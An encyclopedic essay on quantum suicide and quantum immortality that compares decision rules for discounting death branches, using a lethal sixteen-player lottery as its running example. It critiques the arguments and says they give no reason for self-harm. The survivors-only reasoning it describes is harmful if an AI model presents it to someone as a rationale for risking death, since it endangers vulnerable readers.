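# Quantum suicide and discounting the branches where one dies: the arguments and the danger of reckless experiments

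## The thought experiment and the ideas it rests on

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment in the philosophy of physics in which a quantum event decides whether the experimenter lives or dies. It matters mainly because of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the American physicist Hugh Everett III proposed in 1957. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs in some branch of reality, so the experimenter dies in some branches and lives on in others. Some writers have concluded from this that one should always expect to find oneself surviving, a claim called quantum immortality. Others have asked whether people facing such an event may ignore the branches where they die when deciding what to do.

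None of these arguments is a reason to harm oneself, and the idea's defenders say so. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) takes quantum immortality seriously but insists that it is no argument for suicide. Anyone who has suicidal thoughts should contact a crisis line or someone they trust.

### Branches, weight and the Born rule

Physicists describe a system by its quantum state, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. A state can combine several possibilities at once. The spin of a silver atom, for example, always comes out either "up" or "down" when someone measures it along a given direction, but before the measurement the atom can be in the state

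α |up⟩ + β |down⟩

Here α and β are the amplitudes, numbers whose squared sizes add up to one. Under the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are 0.8 for up and 0.6 for down, the atom comes out up with probability 0.64 and down with probability 0.36.

In many textbook accounts the measurement makes the state collapse, so that one term remains and the other vanishes. Everett did away with the collapse. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, reduces the many-worlds view to a single postulate, that every isolated system obeys the Schrödinger equation at all times. The universe as a whole is an isolated system and the observer is part of it, so the measurement has to end in the combined state

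α |up⟩ |observer who saw up⟩ + β |down⟩ |observer who saw down⟩

Both observers are there, and both remember the same life up to the measurement.

Tegmark points out that Everett did not postulate the splitting of the world that people often picture at that instant. Decoherence keeps the two terms apart. Air, light and everything else nearby interact with the result, and after that the terms have practically no effect on each other. A branch is one of these effectively separate courses of events. Since the separation is a matter of degree, there is no exact number of branches, and nobody can get probabilities by counting them. The relevant quantity is a branch's weight, its squared amplitude. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) explains that when a branch divides into two equal ones, each has half the weight of the original. Someone who lives safely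 through thousands of branchings has the same total weight at the end as at the beginning.

If every outcome is certain to occur, it is not obvious why weight should act as probability. Long runs of measurements provide part of the answer. Suppose an observer measures ten atoms, each with equal amplitudes for up and down. The final state has 1,024 terms of equal weight, one for each sequence of results. In 672 of them the observer has recorded four, five or six ups, and in only one has she recorded ten. With more atoms, the share of lopsided records approaches zero, so nearly every observer finds what looks like a fair random process. Unequal amplitudes need a further argument. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have tried to derive the Born rule from axioms of rational choice, but whether they succeeded is still disputed.

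Tegmark also borrows a thought experiment from the physicist Lev Vaidman. The observer sleeps through a measurement, and an assistant moves her bed into one of two identical rooms according to the result. When she wakes, she doesn't know which room she is in, so she can give each a probability of one half. This gives "probability" a clear meaning, provided that someone wakes up in each room.

### Expected utility

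Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good she considers it. For each act, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the products, then picks the act with the largest total. If she accepts many-worlds, she uses branch weights in place of probabilities.

Suppose a quantum bet leads to a good result, with utility 20, in branches of total weight 1/4, and to a poor one, with utility 4, in branches of total weight 3/4. The bet is worth

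1/4 × 20 + 3/4 × 4 = 5 + 3 = 8

She should bet if declining gives her a utility of 7 in every branch, but not if it gives her 9, even though she is certain that the good result will occur in some branch. An agent who follows the all-branches rule always chooses the act with the highest sum of weight times utility over every branch, including those where she is dead.

### The experiment

Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment of 1935 has a cat in a closed box, where a quantum event decides whether the cat lives. Quantum suicide has the experimenter in the cat's place. In the simplest version a device makes a measurement with two outcomes of equal weight. One outcome leaves the experimenter unharmed and the other kills him at once, before he can notice the result. (Tegmark later spelled out that the death must be that quick, that it must be complete, and that the chance must be truly quantum,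 in a note that Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, reprints.)

If measurement collapses the state, the experimenter faces an ordinary even chance of death. If many-worlds is true, the experiment produces two branches, each of weight 1/2. One contains a successor, a later person who continues the experimenter's memories and character. The other, a death branch, contains no successor.

Tegmark imagines ten rounds in a row. On many-worlds, the branch in which the experimenter survives all ten has a weight of 1/1,024. On a collapse view, the probability of surviving all ten is also 1/1,024, but only many-worlds guarantees that a survivor exists. Tegmark held that on many-worlds the experimenter will certainly experience ten survivals, and can then rule out collapse with about 99.9 percent confidence. An assistant who watches sees the experimenter die in branches that make up 1,023/1,024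 of the weight. In the remaining branch, the assistant sees something very improbable, but equally improbable on both views. Tegmark therefore concluded that experimenters could convince themselves of many-worlds but never convince anyone else.

### Where the idea came from

Everett published nothing about this, and his biographers disagree about what he thought in private. Eugene Shikhovtsev, relying on Keith Lynch's memories of 1979 and 1980, reports that Everett firmly believed many-worlds guaranteed him immortality, because at each branching his consciousness would follow a path that did not lead to death. Mallah treats this as fact and says Everett may have believed it as early as 1957. Peter Byrne, in a 2010 biography, agrees that Everett talked about quantum suicide but thinks it unlikely that he believed in the immortality, since the theory guarantees only that most of the player's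 copies will die. That is a decent objection to the idea but poor evidence about Everett, who may have believed it anyway. Lynch's memories are at least testimony, though they are weak support for a belief supposedly held since the 1950s.

The idea appeared in print in 1986, when the physicist Euan Squires noted in *The Mystery of the Quantum World* that, if many-worlds is true, a player whose life depends on a quantum measurement should always expect to survive. The roboticist Hans Moravec published it independently in 1987, as did Bruno Marchal in 1988, in a conference paper on computer science and the philosophy of mind. It became widely known through Tegmark's paper, which circulated in September 1997 and appeared in a journal in 1998. Many-worlds was by then a respectable minority view. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the paper, it got 8 of 48 votes, compared with 13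 for the Copenhagen interpretation and 18 for none of the options or undecided.

Philosophers soon took it up. Peter Lewis (2000), in *What is it like to be Schrodinger's cat?*, discussed a fifty-fifty case under the "many minds" interpretation, a close relative of many-worlds. Papineau, who replied in 2003, summarizes the apparent conclusion that you should get into the box with the cat, since your only successor is certain to come out unharmed. Another philosopher, David Lewis, made a similar argument in a lecture in Canberra in June 2001. He said that one should never expect the experience of being dead because "there is no such experience" (quoted in the blog post *Expecting Immortality*, 2007). He died less than four months later, and the lecture was published in 2004 along with a reply, *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (Papineau 2004), which defends the ordinary use of probability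 on many-worlds.

### The sixteen-player gamble

Tegmark's experimenter risks death to learn something, but in other versions the reward is money. In one, which Bruce described as a classic in 2004, a lottery player arranges to survive only if the ticket wins. Christian Szegedy proposed a group version in *quantum russian roulette*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its small numbers make it a convenient test case.

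Sixteen people each pay 50,000 dollars into a pot, for a total of 800,000 dollars, and go to sleep. A device reads four quantum bits, each of which comes out 0 or 1 with equal weight. There are 16 possible results, from 0000 to 1111, and each player is assigned a different one. The player whose result comes up wakes and takes the pot, while the other fifteen die painlessly in their sleep.

On the many-worlds interpretation, all sixteen results occur, each in a branch of weight 1/16. Every branch contains one rich survivor and fifteen dead players, and every player survives in exactly one branch. Szegedy infers that each player will therefore experience only going into a room and waking up 750,000 dollars richer. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* quotes this key step in order to dispute it.

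As a bet for money, the game is exactly even. A player wins 800,000 dollars with weight 1/16, so the expected winnings are 50,000 dollars, the same as the price of entry. The pot alone therefore gives a player who is neutral about financial risk no reason to play. If the game looks attractive, it must be because of how she treats the remaining 15/16 of the weight, where she is dead.

### Expecting, choosing and learning

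People who discuss games like this one tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: what a player should expect, whether she should play, and whether a survivor has gained evidence for many-worlds.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a philosophy paper, distinguishes immortalists, who hold that one should always expect to survive, from mortalists, who hold that one should expect death and survival in proportion to their weights, much as in a single world governed by chance. The paper's example of an immortalist is Tegmark as of 1998, though he has since given up that view. Wallace, Papineau and the physicist Sean Carroll are mortalists who accept many-worlds. Before the sixteen-player game, an immortalist fully expects to wake up rich, while a mortalist gives that a 1 in 16 chance.

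The dispute about evidence is over what exactly the survivor has observed. The experimenter might begin the ten rounds with even odds between many-worlds and collapse. If the observation is that a successor exists, it was certain under many-worlds and had a probability of 1/1,024 under collapse, so the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of many-worlds. But Papineau objects that the survivor knows something more specific, "I am the one who survived". That has a probability of 1/1,024 on either view, so the odds stay even.

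*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that after an ordinary measurement two people can say "I", one who saw up and one who saw down, so finding out which one you are tells you something new. After quantum suicide, only the survivor can say it. Learning that "I" am the survivor therefore tells me nothing new, unless there is some further fact about who a person is, beyond memory and character, and most of the philosophers in question reject any such fact. The paper adds that Papineau's objection has the same form as a well-known objection to using many universes to explain why the constants of physics permit life. Someone who accepts that kind of explanation, as several mortalists are inclined to, has some trouble rejecting the survivor's inference.

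Mallah reaches Papineau's answer with a different argument. If 200 people in a population of ten billion try a single round, about 100 of them survive in a single world, while on many-worlds half of their total weight remains. Either way, survivors of the experiment make up about 100 in ten billion of the people there are, so finding oneself among them favours neither view. This holds only because other people exist. Mallah grants that if the experimenter were the only observer there had ever been, surviving many rounds would be evidence for many-worlds. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many bystanders there are, and an immortalist can fairly ask why bystanders should matter. The sixteen-player game adds a further complication, because somebody wakes up rich there even if there is only one world, so only the survival of a particular player could be evidence, not the mere existence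 of a survivor.

None of this settles whether one should play. Mallah says it would be a mistake for the lone observer to go another round, even with good evidence for many-worlds, because each round halves the amount of conscious life the experimenter has left. A person can also be drawn to the game without believing in quantum immortality. In the discussion under *quantum russian roulette*, Szegedy denies that many-worlds implies immortality and suggests that the lucky escapes might extend life by less and less until they run out in every branch. He still thinks playing could make sense, because he assigns a large negative utility to dying in all branches, and a player of this game dies in only fifteen of the sixteen.

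## Zero utility, dropped branches and indifference to death

People who find the sixteen-player game attractive often say they are "not counting" the death branches or "zeroing them out". These phrases can refer to two different rules. A player can give each death branch a utility of zero and keep its weight in the sum, or she can drop the death branches and redistribute their weight among the branches where she is alive. The two rules can recommend opposite choices, and much of the confusion about quantum gambling comes from mixing them up.

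### Three rules

Suppose an act leads to several branches. Write wᵢ for the weight of branch i and uᵢ for its utility. Under the all-branches rule, the value of the act is

V(all) = Σ wᵢuᵢ, summed over every branch

Here a death branch can have any utility the agent thinks right.

The death-as-zero rule sets that utility to zero, so only the other branches contribute:

V(zero) = Σ wᵢuᵢ, summed over the branches with a living successor

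The weights in this sum no longer add up to one. The survivors-only rule rescales them so that they do. If S is the total weight of the branches with a living successor, then

V(survivors) = V(zero) / S

If an act leaves a successor in a quarter of the total weight, and the utility there is 12, the act is worth 3 under the death-as-zero rule and 12 under the survivors-only rule. When two acts carry the same risk of death, S is the same for both, so the rules rank them the same way. The rules can rank two acts differently only when one is more dangerous than the other, which is the case that matters here.

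Dividing by S has the odd result that the survivors-only value doesn't fall as the risk of death grows. The act above is still worth 12 if the successor's branches have a total weight of one in a billion. When S reaches 0, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no value. Szegedy's large negative utility for dying in all branches could fill that gap, but the value would then drop abruptly at S = 0. A successor in one branch of tiny weight would be as good as survival everywhere, while having no successor would be a catastrophe. The all-branches rule can't produce such a drop with finite utilities, because a tiny change in weight changes the value only slightly.

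Both ways of discounting death, through utility and through probability, appear in the philosophical dispute about getting into the box with Schrödinger's cat. In Peter Lewis's version, anyone who refuses runs a significant risk of a punishment that is pretty bad but not life-threatening. Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, asks why that risk should outweigh an even chance of death, and considers several possible reasons. One is that only experiences matter, so an outcome without any is "of no value, positive or negative". Another is Lewis's view that if an observer has successors for only some outcomes, the probabilities of those outcomes must be rescaled to sum to one. Papineau calls this "premature renormalization" because it gives the person still deciding a certainty that only the later survivor is entitled to.

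The argument about utility leads to the death-as-zero rule, and the argument about probability leads to the survivors-only rule. Even Papineau briefly conflates them when he has the believer in experiences conclude that fatal outcomes "should be eliminated from expected utility calculations". This doesn't follow from their having no value, because an outcome with zero utility still keeps its share of the weight, leaving less for the other outcomes.

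Theorists of artificial agents face the same choice. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, relies on hypotheses whose predicted probabilities can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that anyone who wants to give such an agent a general utility function has to interpret the missing probability. If we treat it as the chance that the agent dies, we must assign a utility to histories that stop early. Otherwise we must rescale the probabilities to add up to one, or find a decision rule that works without rescaling them.

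### Where zero lies

"Give death a utility of zero" sounds like a definite instruction, but it has no content until someone has placed the zero.

Utilities in the standard theory come from preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each (a positive linear transformation) gives another function that fits her preferences just as well. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Both scales measure the same temperatures, but zero degrees is a different temperature on each.

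Someone who wants a meaningful zero therefore has to argue for it separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, the argument would have to establish, for example, that a rational agent's preferences should include "a privileged zero-utility option". Health economists adopt a zero by convention when they calculate quality-adjusted life-years, counting a year in perfect health as one and death as zero. If an agent's scale already has its zero at death, the death-as-zero rule is identical to the all-branches rule.

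With any other scale, the rule changes the agent's choices, and it is easy to see how. Add a constant b to the utility of every branch. Under the all-branches rule, the value of every act goes up by b, since the weights sum to one, and the ranking stays the same. The survivors-only rule is equally safe, because its rescaled weights also sum to one. Under the death-as-zero rule, however, the living branches go up by b while the death branches stay at zero, so the value of an act goes up by b × S. Safe acts gain more than dangerous ones if b is positive, and lose more if b is negative. With a large enough positive b, the agent cares about little except staying alive. With a large enough negative b, it prefers whatever is most likely to kill it. (Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a result of this kind for formal agents, which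 avoid certain death when rewards are non-negative and seek it when rewards are negative.)

### The sixteen-player gamble

Suppose a player in the sixteen-player game assigns a utility of 0 to being dead, 10 to her ordinary life and 11 to life with the pot. She would be indifferent between her ordinary life and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of being rich and a 1/11 chance of death, since 10/11 × 11 = 10. So she would accept a risk of death of up to about 9 percent to become rich. That is already very reckless, but the game carries a risk of death of nearly 94 percent.

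Under the death-as-zero rule, playing is worth

1/16 × 11 + 15/16 × 0 = 11/16, or about 0.69

Declining is worth 10, far more than playing, so she declines. The all-branches rule gives the same numbers, because this scale assigns death a utility of zero. Under the survivors-only rule, she drops the fifteen death results and rescales the remaining weight of 1/16 to 1. Playing is then worth 11, so she plays.

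Now subtract 10 from everything, so that death is −10, ordinary life is 0 and rich life is 1. Her preferences are exactly the same as before. Playing is worth

1/16 × 1 + 15/16 × (−10) = −149/16, or about −9.3

and declining is worth 0. She still declines, and by the same margin.

But suppose someone decides that death should count for nothing and replaces the −10 on this second scale with 0. Playing is now worth 1/16 and declining is worth 0, so she plays. The replacement changes her preferences, although it looks like a small correction. Death and her ordinary life now have the same utility, so she is indifferent between dying and carrying on as she is. She would accept any risk of death short of certainty for a chance of being rich, whereas before she would accept at most 9 percent.

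| Rule | Utilities of death, ordinary life and rich life | Playing | Declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-branches | 0, 10, 11 | 0.69 | 10 | Decline |
| All-branches | −10, 0, 1 | −9.31 | 0 | Decline |
| Death-as-zero | 0, 10, 11 | 0.69 | 10 | Decline |
| Death-as-zero | 0 (reset from −10), 0, 1 | 0.06 | 0 | Play |
| Survivors-only | dropped, 10, 11 | 11 | 10 | Play |
| Survivors-only | dropped, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | Play |

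The comparison also works without a utility scale. Under the all-branches rule, playing makes sense only if the gain from ordinary life to riches is more than fifteen times the loss from ordinary life to death. For the player above, the gain is a tenth of the loss.

An agent that is indifferent between death and its present life would also play the game in a single world. If an ordinary sixteen-sided die replaced the quantum device, the expected utility would still be 1/16 for playing and 0 for declining. Papineau uses this as an objection to the argument from experience. If outcomes without experience didn't matter, people who have never heard of many-worlds should also ignore their own deaths, and hardly anyone thinks they should. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the immortalist but concedes the point, because a reason that works equally well in a single world can't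 be what many-worlds adds. A commenter under *quantum russian roulette* goes further and says that the comfort of surviving in some world corresponds to no term in the expected utility calculation. That is true of the all-branches and death-as-zero rules, but the survivors-only rule accounts for that comfort by dividing by S. A defence of the gamble that really depends on many-worlds therefore has to defend dropping branches.

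Papineau adds that the absolute value of death is irrelevant, because expected utility depends only on how futures compare. If a future is good because it contains my experiences, a future without them is worse. He also denies that only experiences matter. A person can reasonably care whether her secret garden flourishes after her death, even if she knows nobody will ever enjoy it.

### Why the two rules are easy to confuse

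People often measure a bet's value as a gain or loss from where they are now, so the status quo is worth zero. If they also assign zero to death, declining is worth 0 and playing is worth S times its survivors-only value. S is positive whenever the bet leaves at least one successor, so multiplying by it doesn't change the sign of the value. The death-as-zero rule and the survivors-only rule therefore give the same answer on whether to take any such bet, and someone who only looks at single bets may never notice that the rules differ.

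The death-as-zero rule and the survivors-only rule can value the same bets differently. Suppose an agent can use either of two devices to try to win a million dollars. The agent wins and lives in 99.99 percent of the weight with one device and in 0.01 percent with the other, and dies in the rest. If the prize has a utility of 1 and death counts as zero, the devices are worth 0.9999 and 0.0001, so the agent strongly prefers the safer one. Under the survivors-only rule, both are worth exactly 1, and the agent wouldn't pay a cent for the safer device. I suspect that many people who are drawn to quantum gambling would balk at this, in which case they don't believe the survivors-only rule.

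A bet in dollars also shows the difference between assigning death zero utility and dropping the branches where one dies. A device reads two quantum bits. On 00 the player gets nothing, on 11 she gets 100 dollars, and on 01 or 10 she dies. Each result has a weight of 1/4. If death counts as zero dollars, the bet is worth 1/4 × 100 = 25 dollars. If she drops the death branches, 00 and 11 each have a rescaled weight of 1/2, and the bet is worth 50 dollars.

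The figure of 25 dollars also depends on which outcome counts as zero. It treats dying as equivalent to buying the bet and getting nothing back. If she pays a price p in advance and instead counts death as no change from her position before paying, she loses p on 00, gains 100 − p on 11, and counts 01 and 10 as 0, for a weighted total of 25 − p/2. This is positive for any price below 50 dollars, the same limit as under the survivors-only rule. Neither version treats her death as worse than losing the price of the bet.

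### Discarding the death branches

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* says that an immortalist should accept that the death branches exist, but that these branches should be "discarded altogether" rather than given a utility of zero. This is because the paper treats the immortalist's question as a conditional one: given that I will have successors somewhere, what should they expect to experience? It compares this with asking what sort of home I could provide if I had a child. My income in the futures where I stay childless is irrelevant to that question, so I can leave those futures out without making a mistake about their probabilities.

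The comparison works for the question about the home but less well for the decision. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't decide by imagining only the futures that contain one, because she also has to ask how good her life would be without one. Similarly, "my successor will be rich" can be the right answer to the conditional question, but the choice to play still depends on what happens in the branches that carry the other 15/16 of the weight. The paper grants that a mortalist can deny that conditional questions are a proper basis for choice, but replies that nothing objective forces an agent to care about branches in which it has no experiences. That may be so, but it makes the survivors-only rule an optional preference, and many-worlds by itself gives nobody a reason to adopt it.

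The paper also limits how much an agent may discard. Its immortalist ignores the death branches only when assessing utility that comes from personal experience, and can still care across all branches about the garden or anything else that doesn't require being there. Such an agent has to split its utility into these two parts and apply a different rule to each. The survivors-only values in the table apply to a player who cares only about personal experience.

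### Lives below zero

Under the death-as-zero rule, an agent prefers death to any life with negative utility. If zero marks the point at which the agent itself considers life no better than death, the rule adds nothing to its existing preferences. If zero is set at the status quo, the rule absurdly makes every setback worse than death.

A harmless version of the sixteen-player game shows this. The winner still takes the pot, but the fifteen losers wake up alive and 50,000 dollars poorer. On the original scale, put a loser's life at 9.5. The harmless game is then worth

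1/16 × 11 + 15/16 × 9.5 = 9.59

An agent following the all-branches rule narrowly declines the harmless game, worth 9.59, because ordinary life is worth 10. It values the lethal game far lower, at 0.69. If we instead set ordinary life at 0, so that a loser's life is worth −0.5, and reset death to 0, the harmless game is worth about −0.41 and the lethal one about 0.06. The agent then refuses to risk its savings in the harmless game but accepts the lethal one. The survivors-only rule leads to the same choices, with values of 9.59 for the harmless game, 10 for declining and 11 for the lethal game.

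The winning branch has the same weight and the same pot in both games. The only difference is that the lethal device replaces a slightly poorer life with death in the losing branches, which together have fifteen sixteenths of the weight.

### Ignoring a branch and being dead in it

*Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012), a short blog post, compares two lotteries. In the first, two strangers each put the same sum into a pot, a quantum event kills one of them, and the survivor takes the money. The second is identical except that the loser lives. The post argues that which lottery you prefer should depend almost entirely on whether you would rather be dead if you lost. This seems right, and comparing the two lotteries is a better test than asking whether the lethal one sounds attractive, because the prize is the same in both and so doesn't affect the choice.

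The test also shows the difference between ignoring a bad branch and arranging to be dead in it. Someone who buys an ordinary lottery ticket may think only about winning. If many-worlds is true and the draw is a quantum event, she does win in some branch, but in nearly all the others she has a successor who must live with losing, even if she never thought about those successors. The survivors-only rule counts these losing branches too, because she is alive in them. She can exclude one only by dying in it. An agent that follows the rule therefore has a reason to arrange its own death in bad branches, which makes the rule much more dangerous than wishful thinking.

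Maximizing V(survivors) can favor dropping even good branches, because V(survivors) is an average and removing anything below the average raises it. Take three branches of equal weight with utilities of 9, 10 and 11, all of them good lives. Their average is 10. If the agent arranges to die in the branch worth 9, the average rises to 10.5, and if it also arranges to die in the branch worth 10, the average rises to 11. An agent with complete control over its fate would therefore keep only its best branch, which is a separate problem from any inconsistency over time.

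The philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed the role of averages by February 1998, a few months after Tegmark's paper began to circulate. In the email *Re: another paradox and a solution*, Bostrom (1998) describes a gamble of this sort as a way of eliminating "poverty-branches", and compares it to raising the average standard of living by killing the poor. He writes that if you cared only about the average prosperity of your future continuations, it might be rational to kill off the poorest 99 percent of them. He concludes that people also care how many continuations enjoy a given standard of living, and that the gamble then loses its appeal. If we consider the weight of the continuations instead of their number, his argument is a reason to stop dividing by S.

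The same issue divides average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, from total utilitarianism, which adds the welfare up. A commenter under *quantum russian roulette* argues that the average view would require repeatedly killing everyone below the average until only the happiest person was left. Others reply that the average wouldn't rise, because the killings would make the remaining people miserable. That reply may help the average view in a single world, where the survivors know about the killings and fear being next. It helps the survivors-only rule much less, because a successor in one branch has practically no contact with successors in other branches and needn't be worse off without them.

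## The argument for expecting only survival

Defenders of the survivors-only rule usually claim that anyone who accepts many-worlds ought to leave out the death branches. Few people adopt the rule because they like high averages. Its defenders argue instead that if a player should expect with certainty to survive, her death shouldn't influence her choice, however bad it would be.

### Four premises

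Suppose that a quantum event may kill an agent. The best version of the argument has four premises:

1. Every possible outcome occurs. If survival is possible at all, the agent will have a living successor.
2. Nobody experiences being dead.
3. What the agent should expect is what she will experience. She should divide her expectation among the experiences of her successors, in proportion to the weights of their branches.
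4. In a choice that concerns only herself, each outcome should count in proportion to how strongly she expects it.

Since there is no experience of being dead, a player in the sixteen-player game should expect to experience only the branches where she survives. She should therefore choose as if the game were sure to make her rich, in line with the survivors-only rule.

To reach the survivors-only rule, the argument has to assume that the agent is certain to experience something, a step that is easy to miss. Giving the death branches no expectation doesn't by itself give the living branches more. The player could expect to wake up rich to degree 1/16 and, for the remaining 15/16, expect nothing. *Expecting Immortality* raises this possibility with the question of whether people can have "negative expectations", in the sense of not expecting any further experiences. A player who multiplied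 her utilities by these smaller expectations would get V(zero), not V(survivors), so she would be following the death-as-zero rule.

### The two Lewises

Peter Lewis made the rescaling explicit. On the many minds interpretation, someone who only bets on whether Schrödinger's cat lives will have successors who see each outcome, so she should use the ordinary quantum probabilities. Someone who gets into the box will have a successor for only the outcome in which she survives, so Lewis rescaled that outcome's probability to one. He saw no conflict between giving survival a 50 percent chance and a 100 percent chance, because he took these to be subjective probabilities, relative to a particular observer. He also stipulated that the person in the box doesn't care about the suffering of friends and relatives, which limits the argument to self-regarding choices. He thought the result absurd and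 offered it as an objection to the interpretation.

In his 2001 lecture, David Lewis called the weight of a branch its "intensity" and discussed the rule that expectations should match intensities. Papineau observes that Lewis insisted throughout, without further argument, that the rule applies to expecting experiences and not to expecting events that may go unexperienced. On this reading, a person can divide her expectations only among branches where she is alive.

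He then applied this to every danger, since all causes of death ultimately depend on quantum events. Suppose an accident leaves someone unharmed in branches with 0.1 percent of the weight, badly injured in 0.9 percent, and dead in the other 99 percent. If she counts only the branches where she survives, she should expect to be unharmed with probability 10 percent and badly injured with probability 90 percent. Over a long life the injuries add up. In a passage that Bruce quotes, David Lewis predicted "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death" and compared our fate to that of the Struldbruggs, the immortals in *Gulliver's Travels* who grow ever more infirm. People who had worked with Lewis told Bruce that the idea terrified him.

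David Lewis did not advocate many-worlds either. He thought its problems with probability could not be solved, and he tentatively preferred the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber theory, in which collapse is a real physical process. He thought the prospect of endless decline was a reason to wish many-worlds false, but not a reason to believe it false. Papineau thinks it would count as evidence against many-worlds. Our fear of death presumably evolved because it served our ancestors' interests, so he distrusts a theory on which they would have done much better to ignore the danger. This argument is weak, because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants across the branches, so we would probably fear death even if David Lewis had been right about what to expect.

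### Branches without minds

Many-worlds isn't the only theory that can supply the premise that every outcome occurs. Turchin points out that a very large universe would also suffice, whether or not quantum effects make it large, provided that a person can live on through her copies. The argument therefore depends at least as much on a view about persons as on one about physics.

If every outcome occurs, so does the agent's death. One way to keep it out of the calculation is to deny that there is any branch where she is dead. Some supporters of many minds doubt that the quantum state divides into definite branches by itself, since it can be divided in many acceptable ways, most of which yield nothing a human would recognize. They suggest that conscious minds pick out the branches. In that case there might be no branches without a conscious mind, and someone alone in the world would have no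 death branches to count. Papineau accepts that such a person would have no reason to stay out of the box.

This idea wouldn't help a defender of the sixteen-player game, because bystanders' experiences could also pick out the branches where a player is dead. Papineau adds that someone who reasoned this way would avoid a private gamble but see no danger in an act that would probably destroy all sentient life. Peter Lewis couldn't have relied on the idea either, since he meant his argument to cover versions of many-worlds that give minds no special role. In those versions, decoherence separates the branches whether or not anyone is there.

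### Expecting experience to end

If there is no afterlife, nobody experiences being dead. Wallace objects in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012) that this is just as true if there is only one world. If it meant we couldn't expect oblivion, a patient in a single world with an even chance of dying during an operation would have to be certain of waking up, which is absurd. She can expect her experience to end without expecting to experience anything afterwards.

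The fullest reply is *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, by Mark William O'Brien, accepted by the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2025. O'Brien grants that people in a single world can expect their experience to end, but on many-worlds the patient has a successor who wakes up. He argues that if survival is the continuation of a person's psychology, hers continues without a break. She has only undergone a "failure to fission", which leaves her with one successor where there might have been two.

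That is a fair answer to Wallace, but it changes the argument, which now depends much less on the lack of any experience of death and mainly on whether having a successor somewhere makes it certain that one's own experience will continue. *Expecting Immortality* describes a useful test case, in which a person splits in two like an amoeba and one of the two soon dies. If that one dies before ever waking, perhaps the original person should expect only the survivor's life. If that one is awake for a moment first, the original person should divide her expectation equally between the survivor's life and a short experience followed by nothing. On this view, a moment of awareness reduces her expectation of long-term survival from certainty to one half. A mortalist says one half in both cases, and so doesn't have to explain why a moment of awareness would make that difference.

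### What will happen and what one will experience

People often expect things they will never experience. A parent who buys life insurance does so because she thinks she may die before her children grow up. The premise that expectation concerns only experience therefore needs a defence, even if it sounds obvious.

Papineau contrasts two principles that a believer in many minds could adopt. Under the first, she weighs only the good and bad results that her successors will get. Under the second, she weighs good and bad outcomes "whether or not you have a successor to experience those outcomes". The two principles lead to the same choices whenever she survives every outcome. When she might die, only the first supports getting into the box, and Papineau finds no good reason to prefer it. The second has the advantage of matching what people already think about risking their lives. In his 2004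 reply to David Lewis, he similarly holds that someone who faces an even chance of death should expect the branch where she dies just as much as the branch where she lives.

Deutsch, one of the best-known defenders of many-worlds, makes a similar objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He says the usual way of applying probabilities follows from quantum theory, but immortalists must also assume that decision-makers should ignore the histories in which they are absent. He guesses that this assumption is false. In a 2001 paper, Vaidman conceded that instant death makes it hard to justify using probabilities at all. But he thought it natural to use them here once we have justified them in many other situations, and he considered the large weight of the branches with dead successors a good reason not to play.

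O'Brien doesn't think agreement with ordinary thinking matters much. He finds it surprising that such a radical change in our picture of reality as many-worlds makes so little difference to our decisions. Wallace is comfortable with that, and in 80,000 Hours' *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* he takes the view that the theory mostly shouldn't change how we act. These attitudes don't settle much by themselves, but Deutsch's objection doesn't depend on them. Immortalists use the ordinary weights for every other quantum event, so they need to give a reason for treating death as an exception.

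### The survivor's certainty

Peter Lewis justifies the exception by arguing that probabilities are relative to an observer. Papineau agrees that people act on subjective probabilities, but says these should ideally match the objective ones. In his view, an agent should use the objective probabilities relative to the branch she is on when she decides. Before the event, her probability of survival is 50 percent. Afterwards, her successor is on a more specific branch, where it is 100 percent. Each is right to use the probability at her own time. Papineau accuses Lewis of premature renormalization because he thinks Lewis confuses these two probabilities.

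Someone who has just rolled a six is certain that she rolled one, but that doesn't show she should have been certain beforehand. An immortalist would answer that if she had rolled a five, she would have been there to see it, whereas nobody is there to find out that the agent has died. This difference explains why no successor ever learns of the agent's death, but it isn't obvious why it should make the agent more confident of survival beforehand.

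O'Brien attacks the appeal to objective probabilities. In the many-worlds interpretation every permitted outcome is certain to happen, so O'Brien thinks there are only weights, and the dispute is about how they should guide a rational agent's expectations. He is right that Papineau can't settle the dispute just by treating weights as chances. But Peter Lewis had already granted that acting on weights is no more puzzling than acting on chances in a single world. Since Lewis accepts weights as a guide for someone betting on the cat from outside the box, he can't reject them for someone inside merely because they aren't chances.

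### Two questions about the future

O'Brien's main proposal is that "What should I expect?" is ambiguous. It can mean "What should I expect to happen in the future?", which he calls the objective question, or "In which future(s) should I expect to find myself?", which he calls the subjective question. Before the sixteen-player game, a player should answer the objective question by saying that she will die in branches that make up 15/16 of the weight, and the subjective question by saying that she will find herself in the branch where she is rich.

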